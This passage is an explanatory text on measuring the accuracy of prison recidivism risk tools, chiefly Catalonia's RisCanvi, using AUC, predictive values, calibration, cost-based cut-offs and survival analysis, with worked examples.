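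Help from staff can also distort a new model's weights. If staff respond well to a warning sign, prisoners who show it will rarely come to harm, and a model trained on their records may give the sign little weight. A prison using the new score might then stop giving the help that had made the sign look harmless. Conversely, a high rating could contribute to the reoffending it predicted by delaying a prisoner's move to an open regime and making it harder to find work before release.

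### Faults in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS records that Angwin and colleagues published with *Machine Bias* became a standard dataset for fairness research, but their two-year recidivism file contained a processing error, which Matias Barenstein described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The journalists kept people who did not reoffend only if they had two full years of follow-up, but did not apply this rule to people who did reoffend, so the file included too many reoffenders. Correcting the error lowered the two-year recidivism rate from about 45% to 36%.

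The error also made the positive predictive value too high, because the extra reoffenders increased the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffended. It did not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate stayed about the same. The difference in error rates between black and white defendants, which was the main finding of *Machine Bias*, therefore did not depend on the mistake.

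Singh and Castillo's training data have a similar imbalance, but they introduced it deliberately. For releases from 2015 to 2018, they included 1,958 people who had already reoffended and nobody who had not, because the five-year follow-up would not have ended before their test year, 2019. (This is an example of censoring, which the section on survival methods explains.) Because of this selection, about 55% of the releases in the training data counted as recidivism, compared with 29% in the test data. They kept the incomplete years because models trained only on the complete years were less accurate. The imbalance does not affect the outcomes they used to measure the models' errors, because everyone in the test group had a full five-year follow-up.

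## ROC curves and the AUC

Once researchers know who reoffended, they can check whether those people had higher scores than everyone else. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering.)

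### An ROC curve for ten people

Suppose ten people leave prison with risk scores between 1 and 9. Four of them reoffend, and their scores are 9, 7, 6 and 3. The six who do not reoffend have scores of 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

An ROC curve plots two rates at every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate (FPR). The vertical axis is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of reoffenders labelled high risk, which equals 1 minus the false negative rate. At a cut-off of 10 nobody is high risk, so both rates are zero. Lowering the cut-off one point at a time gives the rest of the curve:

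| Cut-off | Newly labelled high risk | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | 0/4 = 0 | 0/6 = 0 |
| 9 | One reoffender | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/6 = 0 |
| 8 | One non-reoffender | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | One reoffender | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 6 | One of each | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 5 | One non-reoffender | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 4 | One non-reoffender | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
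| 3 | One reoffender | 4/4 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 2 | One non-reoffender | 4/4 = 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 1 | One non-reoffender | 4/4 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

Each reoffender moves the curve up by a quarter, and each non-reoffender moves it right by a sixth. At a cut-off of 6 the curve moves up and right at once, so the line slopes. Random scores would on average produce the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, which has half the square's area under it. The curve for a perfect score would go straight up the left side and then along the top.

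The area under the curve can be split into six vertical strips, each a sixth wide. The curve's average heights in the strips are 0.25, 0.625 (halfway between 0.50 and 0.75, because the curve slopes there), 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. These add up to 4.375, so the area is 4.375 / 6 = 0.729.

The other method compares every reoffender with every non-reoffender, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The reoffender with 9 points outranks all six non-reoffenders, and the one with 7 outranks five. The one with 6 outranks four and ties with one, which counts as half. The one with 3 outranks two. The total is 6 + 5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17.5, so the AUC is 17.5 / 24 = 0.729.

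The methods agree because the square is a grid of 24 rectangles, one for each pair. A rectangle lies under the curve if the reoffender in that pair has the higher score, and above it if the non-reoffender does. The sloping part of the curve cuts the tied pair's rectangle in half.

### Why few reoffenders make the AUC uncertain

With only ten people, one person can change the result a lot. If the reoffender with 3 points had scored 7 instead, the AUC would have been 0.85. Researchers therefore report a range called a 95% confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

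James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common formula for the interval in 1982. For an AUC of A, with r reoffenders and n non-reoffenders, the standard error (SE) is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (r × n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). The interval is A ± 1.96 × SE. For the ten people, the SE is 0.176, so the interval runs from 0.39 to beyond 1. The score could be excellent or worse than chance.

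When non-reoffenders greatly outnumber reoffenders, SE² is close to (Q₂ − A²) / r, so the precision of the AUC estimate depends almost entirely on the number of reoffenders. At an AUC of 0.70, the interval is about ±0.12 with 25 reoffenders, ±0.06 with 100 and ±0.03 with 400.

The same thing happens in tests of PATTERN, the tool used in US federal prisons. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. Police arrested only 102 of the 5,157 women for violence in the first year, and the AUC for violent reoffending among women was 0.760, with an interval from 0.716 to 0.804. About 10,000 of the 35,136 men reoffended in the first year, and the AUC for any reoffending among men was 0.750, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.756.

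### RisCanvi's AUC since 2010

The Catalan prison records contain risk levels but not the scores behind them, so Dribia Data Research calculated the AUCs from its rebuilt formulas. For violence in prison, self-harm and breach of sentence conditions, it looked for incidents in the six months after each assessment. For recidivism, it used each person's last assessment before release in 2015. The audit compares the results with those of 2010 and of the external review in 2017:

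| Outcome | Version | 2010 | 2017 | Latest audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent recidivism | Complete | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Screening | 0.79 | – | 0.68 |
| General recidivism | Complete | – | – | 0.65 |
| | Screening | – | – | 0.68 |
| Self-directed violence | Complete | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| | Screening | 0.87 | – | 0.85 |
| Violence in prison | Complete | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| | Screening | 0.82 | – | 0.76 |
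| Breach of sentence conditions | Complete | 0.84 | – | 0.64 |
| | Screening | 0.46 | – | 0.57 |

The audit gives no confidence intervals, but its error rates imply that 166 of the 2,251 people with a complete assessment reoffended violently and 732 reoffended in any way. With these counts, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval for the AUC of about 0.63 to 0.73 for violent recidivism and 0.63 to 0.67 for general recidivism. The change from 0.69 to 0.68 could therefore be due to chance, but the 2010 figure of 0.80 is well above both intervals.

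Smaller samples of the same data give noticeably different results. Dribia Data Research set aside a fifth of its data to compare the current formulas with a possible replacement. On that fifth, the current formula for violent recidivism had an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.68, and the one for general recidivism had 0.62 instead of 0.65.

Dribia Data Research suspects that the first figures were too high because the developers tested RisCanvi on the data they had used to build it. This can lead to overfitting, which makes a tool seem more accurate than it is. According to Pascual, the developers chose the 43 items by analysing about 800 cases. Of 100 items unrelated to reoffending, about five will appear related to it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Those five will help to rank the people in the original data but nobody else. Overfitting was therefore possible even though experts, not a computer,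 set the weights for violent recidivism.

The audit also suggests that the small amount of data in 2010 may have made the first figures unreliable, that technical details of the formulas may have differed, or that patterns of reoffending may have changed between 2010 and 2022. A gradual change in behaviour does not fit the timing well. The AUC for violent recidivism had already dropped by 2017 and then stayed about the same, and the latest figure describes people who left prison in 2015. The AUCs for violence in prison and self-directed violence also dropped by 2017 and did not fall further. Overfitting would produce a single early drop like this, but nobody can confirm that it was the cause without the original data.

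Breach of sentence conditions is a separate case because its formula changed in 2017. Dribia credits the new formula with the improvement in the screening version. The old AUC there was 0.46, which means that people who broke their conditions tended to have slightly lower scores than those who kept to them. But the AUC of the complete version fell by 0.20, the largest drop in the table, and the audit does not discuss this drop separately.

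General recidivism has no earlier figure for comparison. The analysts found no record of the data used to set its weights, so that data may have included some of the people released in 2015. If it did, even the AUC of 0.65 is a little too high.

### Tests of other tools on new data

To avoid this problem, researchers test a finished tool on people whose records were not used to build it. This is called external validation. In the largest recent test in England and Wales, reported in *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision in the second half of 2018. They used Harrell's C-index, a version of the AUC that allows for people who leave the study early.

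OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, uses 14 facts about a person to predict violent reoffending. Its developers built it with Swedish data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area. The researchers had no data on education or income, so they gave everyone the Swedish average for both. The AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.76 in an earlier validation.

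For LSI-R and COMPAS, the best summary is *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), a review of 36 validation studies. Its main analysis includes only studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developers among the authors. The AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

| Tool | People | Outcome | Follow-up | AUC (95% interval) |
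|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, general | 2,251 people released in Catalonia | Prison or community sentence for a new offence | 4–5 years | 0.65 |
| RisCanvi, violent | The same people | Prison for a new violent offence | 4–5 years | 0.68 |
| OGRS3 | 81,258 people under supervision in England and Wales | Any proven reoffending | 2 years | 0.74 |
| PATTERN, general | 35,136 men released from US federal prisons | Rearrest or return to federal custody | 3 years | 0.775 (0.771–0.780) |
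| PATTERN, violent | The same men | Rearrest for violence | 3 years | 0.770 (0.765–0.776) |
| OxRec | 1,770 people released in England | Suspicion or conviction of a violent offence | 1 year | 0.71 (0.69–0.74) |
| LSI-R | About 38,900 people in six independent studies | Varies from rearrest to return to prison | 1 to nearly 4 years | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |

There is less independent evidence on COMPAS. Only one study in the main analysis by Fazel and colleagues tested it. That study followed 25,009 parolees for two years to see whether police rearrested them, and it gave no confidence interval. According to *Man and machine* (2026), another review found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial, including COMPAS. Dribia Data Research cited an AUC of 0.7 for COMPAS when it called RisCanvi comparable to tools abroad, but its source for that figure was university lecture notes.

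RisCanvi's AUCs for recidivism are similar to those of LSI-R and lower than those of OGRS3 and PATTERN. The AUC also depends on the people in the sample, so a lower value does not prove that RisCanvi is a worse tool. In the study by Craik and colleagues, OGRS3 had a C-index of 0.736 for everyone and 0.711 for those with a full OASys assessment, though the formula was the same. People with a full assessment had more serious records on average and were probably more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Prisoners who receive RisCanvi's complete version may be harder to rank for the same reason.

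The AUC also depends on when the assessment is done. When the National Institute of Justice used the men's first assessment in prison instead of their last, PATTERN's AUC for general recidivism over three years fell from 0.775 to 0.739.

A fair comparison requires testing the tools on the same people. Craik and colleagues did this with OGRS3, which uses only static factors, and OGP2, a newer formula that adds dynamic ones. Among people with a full assessment, the C-index was 0.711 for OGRS3 and 0.717 for OGP2, so the dynamic factors added little to the ranking.

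PATTERN's accuracy fell less sharply on new data than RisCanvi's did. The justice department rebuilt PATTERN in 2021, and the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79. For the people released in 2019, the AUCs at the last assessment were between 0.745 and 0.776. PATTERN's much larger samples probably helped, because chance patterns are weaker in large datasets.

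Researchers do not agree on what counts as a good AUC. Craik and colleagues call values from 0.639 to 0.713 "acceptable" and values of 0.714 or more "good", while Beaudry and colleagues call 0.71 good. Dribia Data Research described RisCanvi's results above 0.65 as good. Fazel and colleagues avoided such thresholds because they vary so much between studies. Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn (2013), in *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies*, reviewed 47 studies and found that all reported the AUC but defined it inconsistently.

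### Tests by a tool's own developers

Studies tend to report better results for a tool when its designers are among the authors. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) combined 104 samples with a total of 30,165 people. It found that the odds ratio, a measure of predictive accuracy, was about twice as high in studies by a tool's designers as in independent ones. An AUC of 0.70 could not double, because the maximum is 1.

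The 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues also found higher AUCs in studies by developers and in small studies. For Static-99, a tool for sex offenders, the highest AUC came from a study with fewer than 500 participants, co-written by one of the tool's developers. Small studies produce more very high and very low AUCs, and researchers may be keener to publish the high ones. However, a statistical test of the larger independent studies found no clear sign of this selective publication.

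Besides bias, another possible explanation is that developers train assessors more carefully than an ordinary prison service does. In that case, their results would show what the tool can achieve under good conditions. A service that wants to know how the tool will perform in daily use still needs an independent test with its own staff. Fazel and colleagues say such tests are rare because most funding comes from government agencies, many of which hire the developers to evaluate their own tools.

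Several of the recent studies above are not fully independent. Philip Howard, who developed OGRS3, co-wrote the Ministry of Justice study. In the 2022 review, every study of OASys came from its developers. Seena Fazel led the development of OxRec and co-wrote its English validation, as well as both reviews that warn about developer bias. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) was the first published external validation of PATTERN. Labrecque and Hester are also the consultants the National Institute of Justice hired for its annual reviews.

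These connections do not make the results wrong, and the samples for OGRS3 and PATTERN are so large that chance is very unlikely to have inflated their results. OxRec needs more evidence. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) is a larger English study of people released between 2008 and 2021, but Fazel co-wrote it too. An outside company produced RisCanvi's latest AUCs, though it worked with prison service staff.

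### What the AUC cannot tell

The AUC takes every cut-off into account, including many that no service would use. Two tools can therefore have the same AUC but differ at the cut-off that matters. Suppose two tools rank the same ten people from highest to lowest risk, with R for a reoffender and N for a non-reoffender:

- Tool A: R R R N N N N N N R
- Tool B: N R R N R R N N N N

Both tools rank the reoffender higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If a treatment programme has three places, tool A gives them all to people who would reoffend, while tool B gives one to someone who would not. If it has six places, tool B includes all four reoffenders, while tool A misses one. The tools' ROC curves cross, which is common and makes comparisons of AUCs misleading, according to *Forks Over Knives* (2020).

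The AUC also does not measure calibration. Halving every percentage a tool produces would not change its AUC, because people would stay in the same order. OxRec ranked people in England fairly well, but the actual risk of violent reoffending was two to three times what it predicted before Beaudry and colleagues adjusted it. One reason was that the English data counted police suspicions, while the Swedish data counted only convictions. In the Ministry of Justice study, the predictor for offences involving indecent images of children had excellent ranking accuracy but greatly underestimated the reoffending rate.

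Most studies would not reveal such errors. Only two of the 36 studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

The AUC does not show how often a high-risk label is right, because it compares reoffenders with non-reoffenders regardless of how many there are of each. PATTERN ranks men about equally well for general and violent recidivism, with AUCs of 0.775 and 0.770. But 68% of the men it placed in the two higher risk levels for general recidivism reoffended within three years, while 32% of those it placed there for violent recidivism were rearrested for a violent offence. The difference is mainly due to the base rates, which were 46.8% for general recidivism and 18.9% for violent recidivism.

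A high-risk label is wrong more often for rarer offences. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that, for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of people labelled high risk reoffend when the base rate is 50%, about 25% when it is 10%, and 10% when it is 3%. At a 3% base rate, the tool could still help a probation service decide whom to offer extra support. If a court used it to keep people in prison, about nine in ten of those detained would not have committed the offence.

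## Cut-offs, predictive values and calibration

RisCanvi's complete version uses two cut-offs to separate low, medium and high risk. How often its ratings are wrong depends on where these cut-offs are set and how well the score ranks people.

### RisCanvi's errors at the cut-offs in use

In its test on people released in 2015, Dribia Data Research treated only a "high" rating as a prediction of reoffending and grouped "medium" with "low". An annex repeats the calculation with "medium" and "high" grouped together. The audit does not report positive predictive values (PPVs), but they can be calculated from its other figures.

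| Outcome, complete version | Ratings counted as positive | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General recidivism | High | 6.4% | 81.3% | about 59% |
| | High or medium | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 51% |
| Violent recidivism | High | 9.9% | 72.3% | about 18% |
| | High or medium | 30.7% | 44.8% | about 12% |

For general recidivism, the formula rated 137 of the 732 reoffenders as high risk, along with 97 of the 1,519 people who did not reoffend. If "medium" also counts as positive, it flags 269 reoffenders and 263 people who did not reoffend. For violent recidivism, the same change raises the share of reoffenders flagged from 28% to 55%, and the share of non-reoffenders flagged from 10% to 31%.

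The FNR for general recidivism is high because the cut-off is high. The audit attributes the many missed reoffenders partly to "extremely low" recidivism of about 5%, but that can't explain the FNR for general recidivism, because about 30% of the people in the data reoffended. The screening version ranks people about equally well but has a much less strict cut-off for general recidivism. It misses 40% of reoffenders instead of 81%, but labels 31% of non-reoffenders high risk instead of 6%.

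The 97 false alarms for general recidivism are unlikely to be cases where staff prevented reoffending. The formula did not exist until 2017, so nobody saw these ratings before the prisoners left in 2015.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy, the share of ratings that turn out to be correct, is especially misleading when the outcome is rare. Prisoners broke their sentence conditions within six months of being assessed in only about 0.5% of cases, so a tool that rated everyone low risk would be about 99.5% accurate but would miss every breach. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox.

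RisCanvi's three results for breach show how misleading the measure can be:

| Formula for breach of sentence conditions | Breaches found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, high | 0% | 96.3% |
| Complete, high | 44% | 76.3% |
| Complete, high or medium | 80% | 39.2% |

The formula that identified no recidivists has the highest accuracy of the three. For violent recidivism, the complete version classified 85.5% of people correctly, while rating nobody high would have classified 92.6% correctly. For general recidivism, the figures were 69.3% for the complete version and 67.5% for rating nobody high. Dribia Data Research reports accuracy for every formula but warns that it is not very informative, because a formula can score well without identifying any recidivists.

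### From error rates to the PPV

The FPR and FNR alone can't show how often a high rating is right, because they leave out the base rate.

Take 1,000 people with a base rate of 7.4% for violent recidivism. Of the 74 who reoffend, RisCanvi rates 27.7% high, or about 20 people. Of the 926 who do not, it rates 9.9% high, or about 92 people. That makes 112 high ratings, of which 20 are right, so the PPV is about 18%. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

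PPV = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a label given the outcome into the probability of the outcome given the label.

The audit reports a base rate of 6.8% for violent recidivism among everyone in its data, which would make the PPV 17%. The 7.4% base rate was calculated from the equation overall accuracy = b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)(1 − FPR), where b is the base rate and the audit reports every other value. For general recidivism, the same method gives a base rate of 32.5% among people with a complete assessment, while the audit gives a slightly uncertain figure of 29% or 30%. The PPV for general recidivism is between 54% and 59%, depending on which base rate is correct.

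Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. A high rating multiplies the odds of reoffending by the likelihood ratio, (1 − FNR) / FPR. This ratio is 2.9 for general recidivism and 2.8 for violent recidivism, so a high rating is almost equally informative in both cases. The PPVs are so far apart because violent recidivism is much rarer. For half of the high ratings for violence to be correct, the FPR would have to fall from 9.9% to about 2.2% while the FNR stayed the same.

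### The 77% figure

Pascual wrongly reported in *El País* in 2021 that 77% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi had rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. The figure came from an official Catalan study of people who finished their sentences in 2010 and were followed for an average of three and a half years. Martínez Garay (2016), in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, had already reprinted the study's results for violent recidivism and explained why they do not support this interpretation.

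| Rating for violent recidivism | People released in 2010 | Reoffended violently | Share | Share among 2015 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26% | about 18% |
| Medium | 171 | 20 | 12% | about 10% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 5% | about 5% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 11% | about 7% |

Of the 70 people who reoffended violently, 54 (77%) had a medium or high rating. This percentage is the true positive rate, or sensitivity. But those 54 were only 18% of the 301 people with a medium or high rating. The newspaper confused the two groups, and the official study had made the mistake easy by calling the 77% the forecast's success rate. It also described an odds ratio of 4.52 as a "probability" of being right, though no probability can exceed 1.

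The PPV of a high rating appears to have fallen from 26% to 18% between the two groups. Most of the drop is due to the 2015 group's lower base rate. At that base rate, the 2010 group's likelihood ratio of 2.9 would give a PPV of about 19%. Chance may also have played a part, because the 2010 figure comes from only 130 people. The groups differ in other ways too. The official study selected people with violent offences or violent behaviour in prison, and Martínez Garay suspects that its table mixes ratings from the complete and screening versions.

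Tools of this kind often have low PPVs. The international reviews that Martínez Garay cites generally found values well below 50%, with large differences between samples. German researchers followed offenders whom courts had to release even though experts considered them very dangerous, and about 70% of the predictions were wrong.

Martínez Garay and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying people at low risk of violence but much weaker at identifying those at high risk. However, about 95% of people rated low risk did not reoffend violently, compared with 93% of everyone released in 2015, so a low rating reduced the estimated risk only from about 7% to 5%.

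### A cut-off as a judgement of costs

Dribia Data Research concluded that no set of cut-offs would make RisCanvi perform well on every measure, and advised against choosing them by calculation alone. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Suppose a tool gives a person a probability p of reoffending, and the probability is accurate. If the service labels the person high risk, there is a 1 − p chance that this is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cost(FP). If it does not, the expected cost is p × cost(FN). Labelling the person has the lower expected cost when:

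p > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN))

The cut-off is 1/3 if a false alarm is half as bad as a miss (weights of 1 and 2), and 2/3 if it is twice as bad (weights of 2 and 1). A person with a 50% risk gets the label only in the first case.

If 400 of 1,000 prisoners have a 10% risk of reoffending, 200 have a 20% risk, 300 have a 50% risk and 100 have a 70% risk, then on average 300 of the 1,000 will reoffend.

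| Who gets the label | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a false alarm is half as bad | Total cost if a false alarm is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 70% risk only | 30 | 230 | 490 | **290** |
| 50% risk and above | 180 | 80 | **340** | 440 |
| 20% risk and above | 340 | 40 | 420 | 720 |
| Everyone | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,400 |

In each column, the total is lowest at the cut-off given by the formula. When a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the best cut-off misses 230 of the 300 reoffenders, so a high FNR does not prove that a cut-off was badly chosen.

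The formula also works in reverse, to estimate the relative weight that an existing cut-off gives to misses and false alarms. In the 2015 group, about 10% of people with a medium rating and 18% of those with a high rating reoffended violently. If risk rises steadily with the score, a person at the cut-off between the two levels had a risk between these figures. Labelling that person high risk makes sense only if a miss is at least five to nine times as bad as a false alarm. For general recidivism, the shares are 44% and 59%, which implies roughly equal weight for the two errors.

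This complicates the audit's conclusion that RisCanvi's cut-offs prioritise avoiding false alarms. The FPR for violent recidivism is low, but the cut-off produces four to five false alarms for every correct high rating. The cut-off misses most violent reoffenders because the formula does not rank people well enough to find more of them without many more false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the person afterwards. A psychologist in the Catalan prison service told Pascual that a high rating does not necessarily rule out leave, and that staff may instead shorten it or require an electronic tag. An unnecessary tag does less harm than an unnecessary year in a closed prison, so the best cut-off for one decision can be wrong for the other, but RisCanvi uses the same levels for both.

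Martínez Garay makes a similar point about VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. VioGén accepts many false alarms so that few women at risk go without protection. Martínez Garay considers this acceptable for police protection, which hardly restricts the accused man's rights, but thinks it would be much more questionable if judges relied on the same risk levels to restrict them. Like Alemán Aróstegui, Martínez Garay considers the choice of which errors to accept a political one, and adds that the public has a right to know how officials have made it.

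Sometimes the number of available places determines the cut-off instead. Dribia Data Research calculated how many cases of self-harm staff could anticipate with its proposed new model if they could act on only some assessments. The 5% of assessments with the highest scores included almost half of the cases, the top 10% included nearly 70%, and the top 25% included 90%. A service that can help one prisoner in ten can choose those with the highest scores without knowing anyone's exact probability of self-harm.

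### How to test calibration

The cost formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. A tool is calibrated if predicted and observed rates agree, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. A calibrated tool can still rank people badly. If 30% of a group reoffend and a tool gives every member a 30% risk, the tool is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its AUC is 0.5.

Suppose the tool in the last example is used in another region, where 1,000 people receive the same predictions but each person's odds of reoffending are half as high.

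| Predicted risk | People | Expected reoffenders | Actual reoffenders | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 21 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 22 | 11% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 197 | 20% |

A calibration plot shows the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the actual reoffending rate on the vertical axis. For a calibrated tool, the points lie close to the diagonal. Here all four points lie below it, so the tool overestimates the risk at every level. The points still rise from left to right because people with higher predictions reoffend more often.

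The observed-to-expected ratio summarises the error in one number. Here it is 197 / 300 = 0.66, while a calibrated tool would have a ratio of 1. A tool that predicts too much reoffending among low-risk people and too little among high-risk people may also have a ratio of 1 because the errors cancel out, so researchers need the plot as well.

The Brier score is the average of each person's squared prediction error, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of reoffending and y is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% gives a squared error of 0.49 for someone who reoffends and 0.09 for someone who does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect tool would score 0.

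In the new region the Brier score is 0.144. Replacing the predictions with the actual rates in the last column would lower it to 0.131, so poor calibration adds 0.013. But in the original region, where every percentage is right, the score is 0.164. The tool scores better in the new region, despite being miscalibrated there, because reoffending is rarer and outcomes are therefore easier to predict. Brier scores are useful for comparing tools on the same people, but can mislead when groups have different base rates.

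The RisCanvi audit includes none of these tests. For violent recidivism, where the scores are only points, the closest substitute is the share of people at each risk level who reoffended.

The audit's figures suggest that its proposed model for self-harm overestimates risk. Almost 17% of assessments received a score above 0.5. If the scores were probabilities, staff should have recorded self-harm after at least 8% of all assessments, but the actual figure was below 3%. Successful prevention could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The model may still rank prisoners well, but a score of 0.95 should not be read as a 95% chance of self-harm.

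### How a tool loses its calibration

A formula's risk estimates can become inaccurate even if it still ranks people as well as before. In Singh and Castillo's Catalan data, the reoffending rate fell from 44% among people released in 2010–2014 to 29% among those released in 2019. If the odds of reoffending fell in the same proportion at every score, a formula calibrated on the first group would have given a 50% risk in 2019 to a person whose risk was really about 34%. With a cut-off of 40%, the service would have wrongly labelled that person high risk.

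A tool that produces only levels has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If reoffending becomes rarer while the weights and cut-offs stay the same, the service still calls the same kind of person "high risk", but a smaller share of those people reoffend.

OxRec, the tool built on Swedish data, ranked people fairly well by risk in England but was poorly calibrated there. The actual risk of violent reoffending was two to three times what it predicted, so someone with a predicted risk of 10% would have had an actual risk of 20% to 30%. A service that offered extra supervision to everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would have missed this person.

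Recalibration can often correct such errors without a new tool. In a logistic regression, changing the constant b₀ multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In the invented example, subtracting 0.69 from b₀ would halve the odds and turn the predictions of 10%, 20%, 50% and 70% into 5%, 11%, 33% and 54%, which match the actual rates. But a service can only calculate the correction if it records who reoffends, and changing the constant is not enough if some risk factors matter more in the new place than in the old one.

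### What "high risk" tells a judge

A little over half the people RisCanvi rates "high risk" for general recidivism go on to reoffend. About one in five of those rated "high risk" for violent recidivism commit another violent offence, although a judge who reads "high risk" in a report may reasonably assume that the person will probably reoffend.

The label describes a relative risk. In the 2010 group, people with a high rating were almost six times as likely to reoffend violently as people with a low one, yet nearly three-quarters of those rated high did not reoffend violently. Martínez Garay argues that courts need to distinguish relative from absolute risk, especially when a person's freedom depends on the assessment. Relative risk is enough to decide who should get the first place on a treatment programme, but it can't show whether the danger is great enough to justify keeping someone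 in prison.

Catalan officials seem aware of this. According to Martínez Garay's later study, they accept that a low rating should lead to a more open regime but that a high one should not automatically lead to a stricter one. Prosecutors, however, tend to give medium and high ratings great weight without considering how often they are wrong. *Using risk assessment tools in criminal law* warns more generally that courts may restrict accused people's rights without enough justification, and that some penal policies wrongly assume the probability of reoffending is easy to estimate.

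A percentage beside the label would help if the report also named the offence and the period. For a prisoner rated high for violent recidivism, it could state that about 18 of every 100 people with this rating who left prison in 2015 returned for a new violent offence within four to five years, compared with 7 of every 100 people released. It should also give the margin of error. Only 253 people in the audit had this rating, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 23%.

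## Survival methods for the time to reoffending

The accuracy tests described so far record only whether someone reoffended within a set period. In a two-year study, a person who reoffends after a week counts the same as one who reoffends after 23 months, while a person who reoffends after 25 months counts as a non-reoffender. There is also no good way to count people who were followed for less than the full period. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death, deals with both problems. It uses both how long researchers followed each person and whether that person reoffended in that time.

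A person is censored if their follow-up ends before researchers know whether or when they reoffend. Someone who left prison 15 months before data collection ended, and had not reoffended by then, is censored at 15 months. Censoring is very common. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, applied survival methods to the COMPAS records of 8,690 defendants in Florida. Police rearrested 2,410 of them, and the other 6,280 were censored.

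The survival function, S(t), is the probability of not having reoffended by time t after release. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of reoffending at time t among people who have not yet reoffended. The hazard usually falls with time. In *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism*, a study of about 14,000 people who had served prison or probation sentences, 5–6% reoffended in each half-year of the first two years, but about 1% in the fifth year.

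### A Kaplan-Meier curve for ten people

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival function from data that include censored people. Suppose a study plans to follow ten people for 24 months after release, but loses track of three early. A later example uses the risk scores in the table.

| Person | Risk score | Month | What happened | Still followed just before | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
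| A | 9 | 3 | Reoffended | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| B | 5 | 4 | Censored | 9 | 0.90 |
| C | 7 | 6 | Reoffended | 8 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79 |
| D | 10 | 9 | Censored | 7 | 0.79 |
| E | 3 | 12 | Reoffended | 6 | 0.79 × 5/6 = 0.66 |
| F | 4 | 15 | Censored | 5 | 0.66 |
| G | 6 | 18 | Reoffended | 4 | 0.66 × 3/4 = 0.49 |
| H, I, J | 8, 2, 1 | 24 | Did not reoffend | 3 | 0.49 |

The estimated share of people who have not reoffended changes only when someone reoffends. It is then multiplied by the share of people still under observation who did not reoffend at that point. B is included in the calculation for month 3 but not in later ones. The estimated two-year reoffending rate is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, or 51%.

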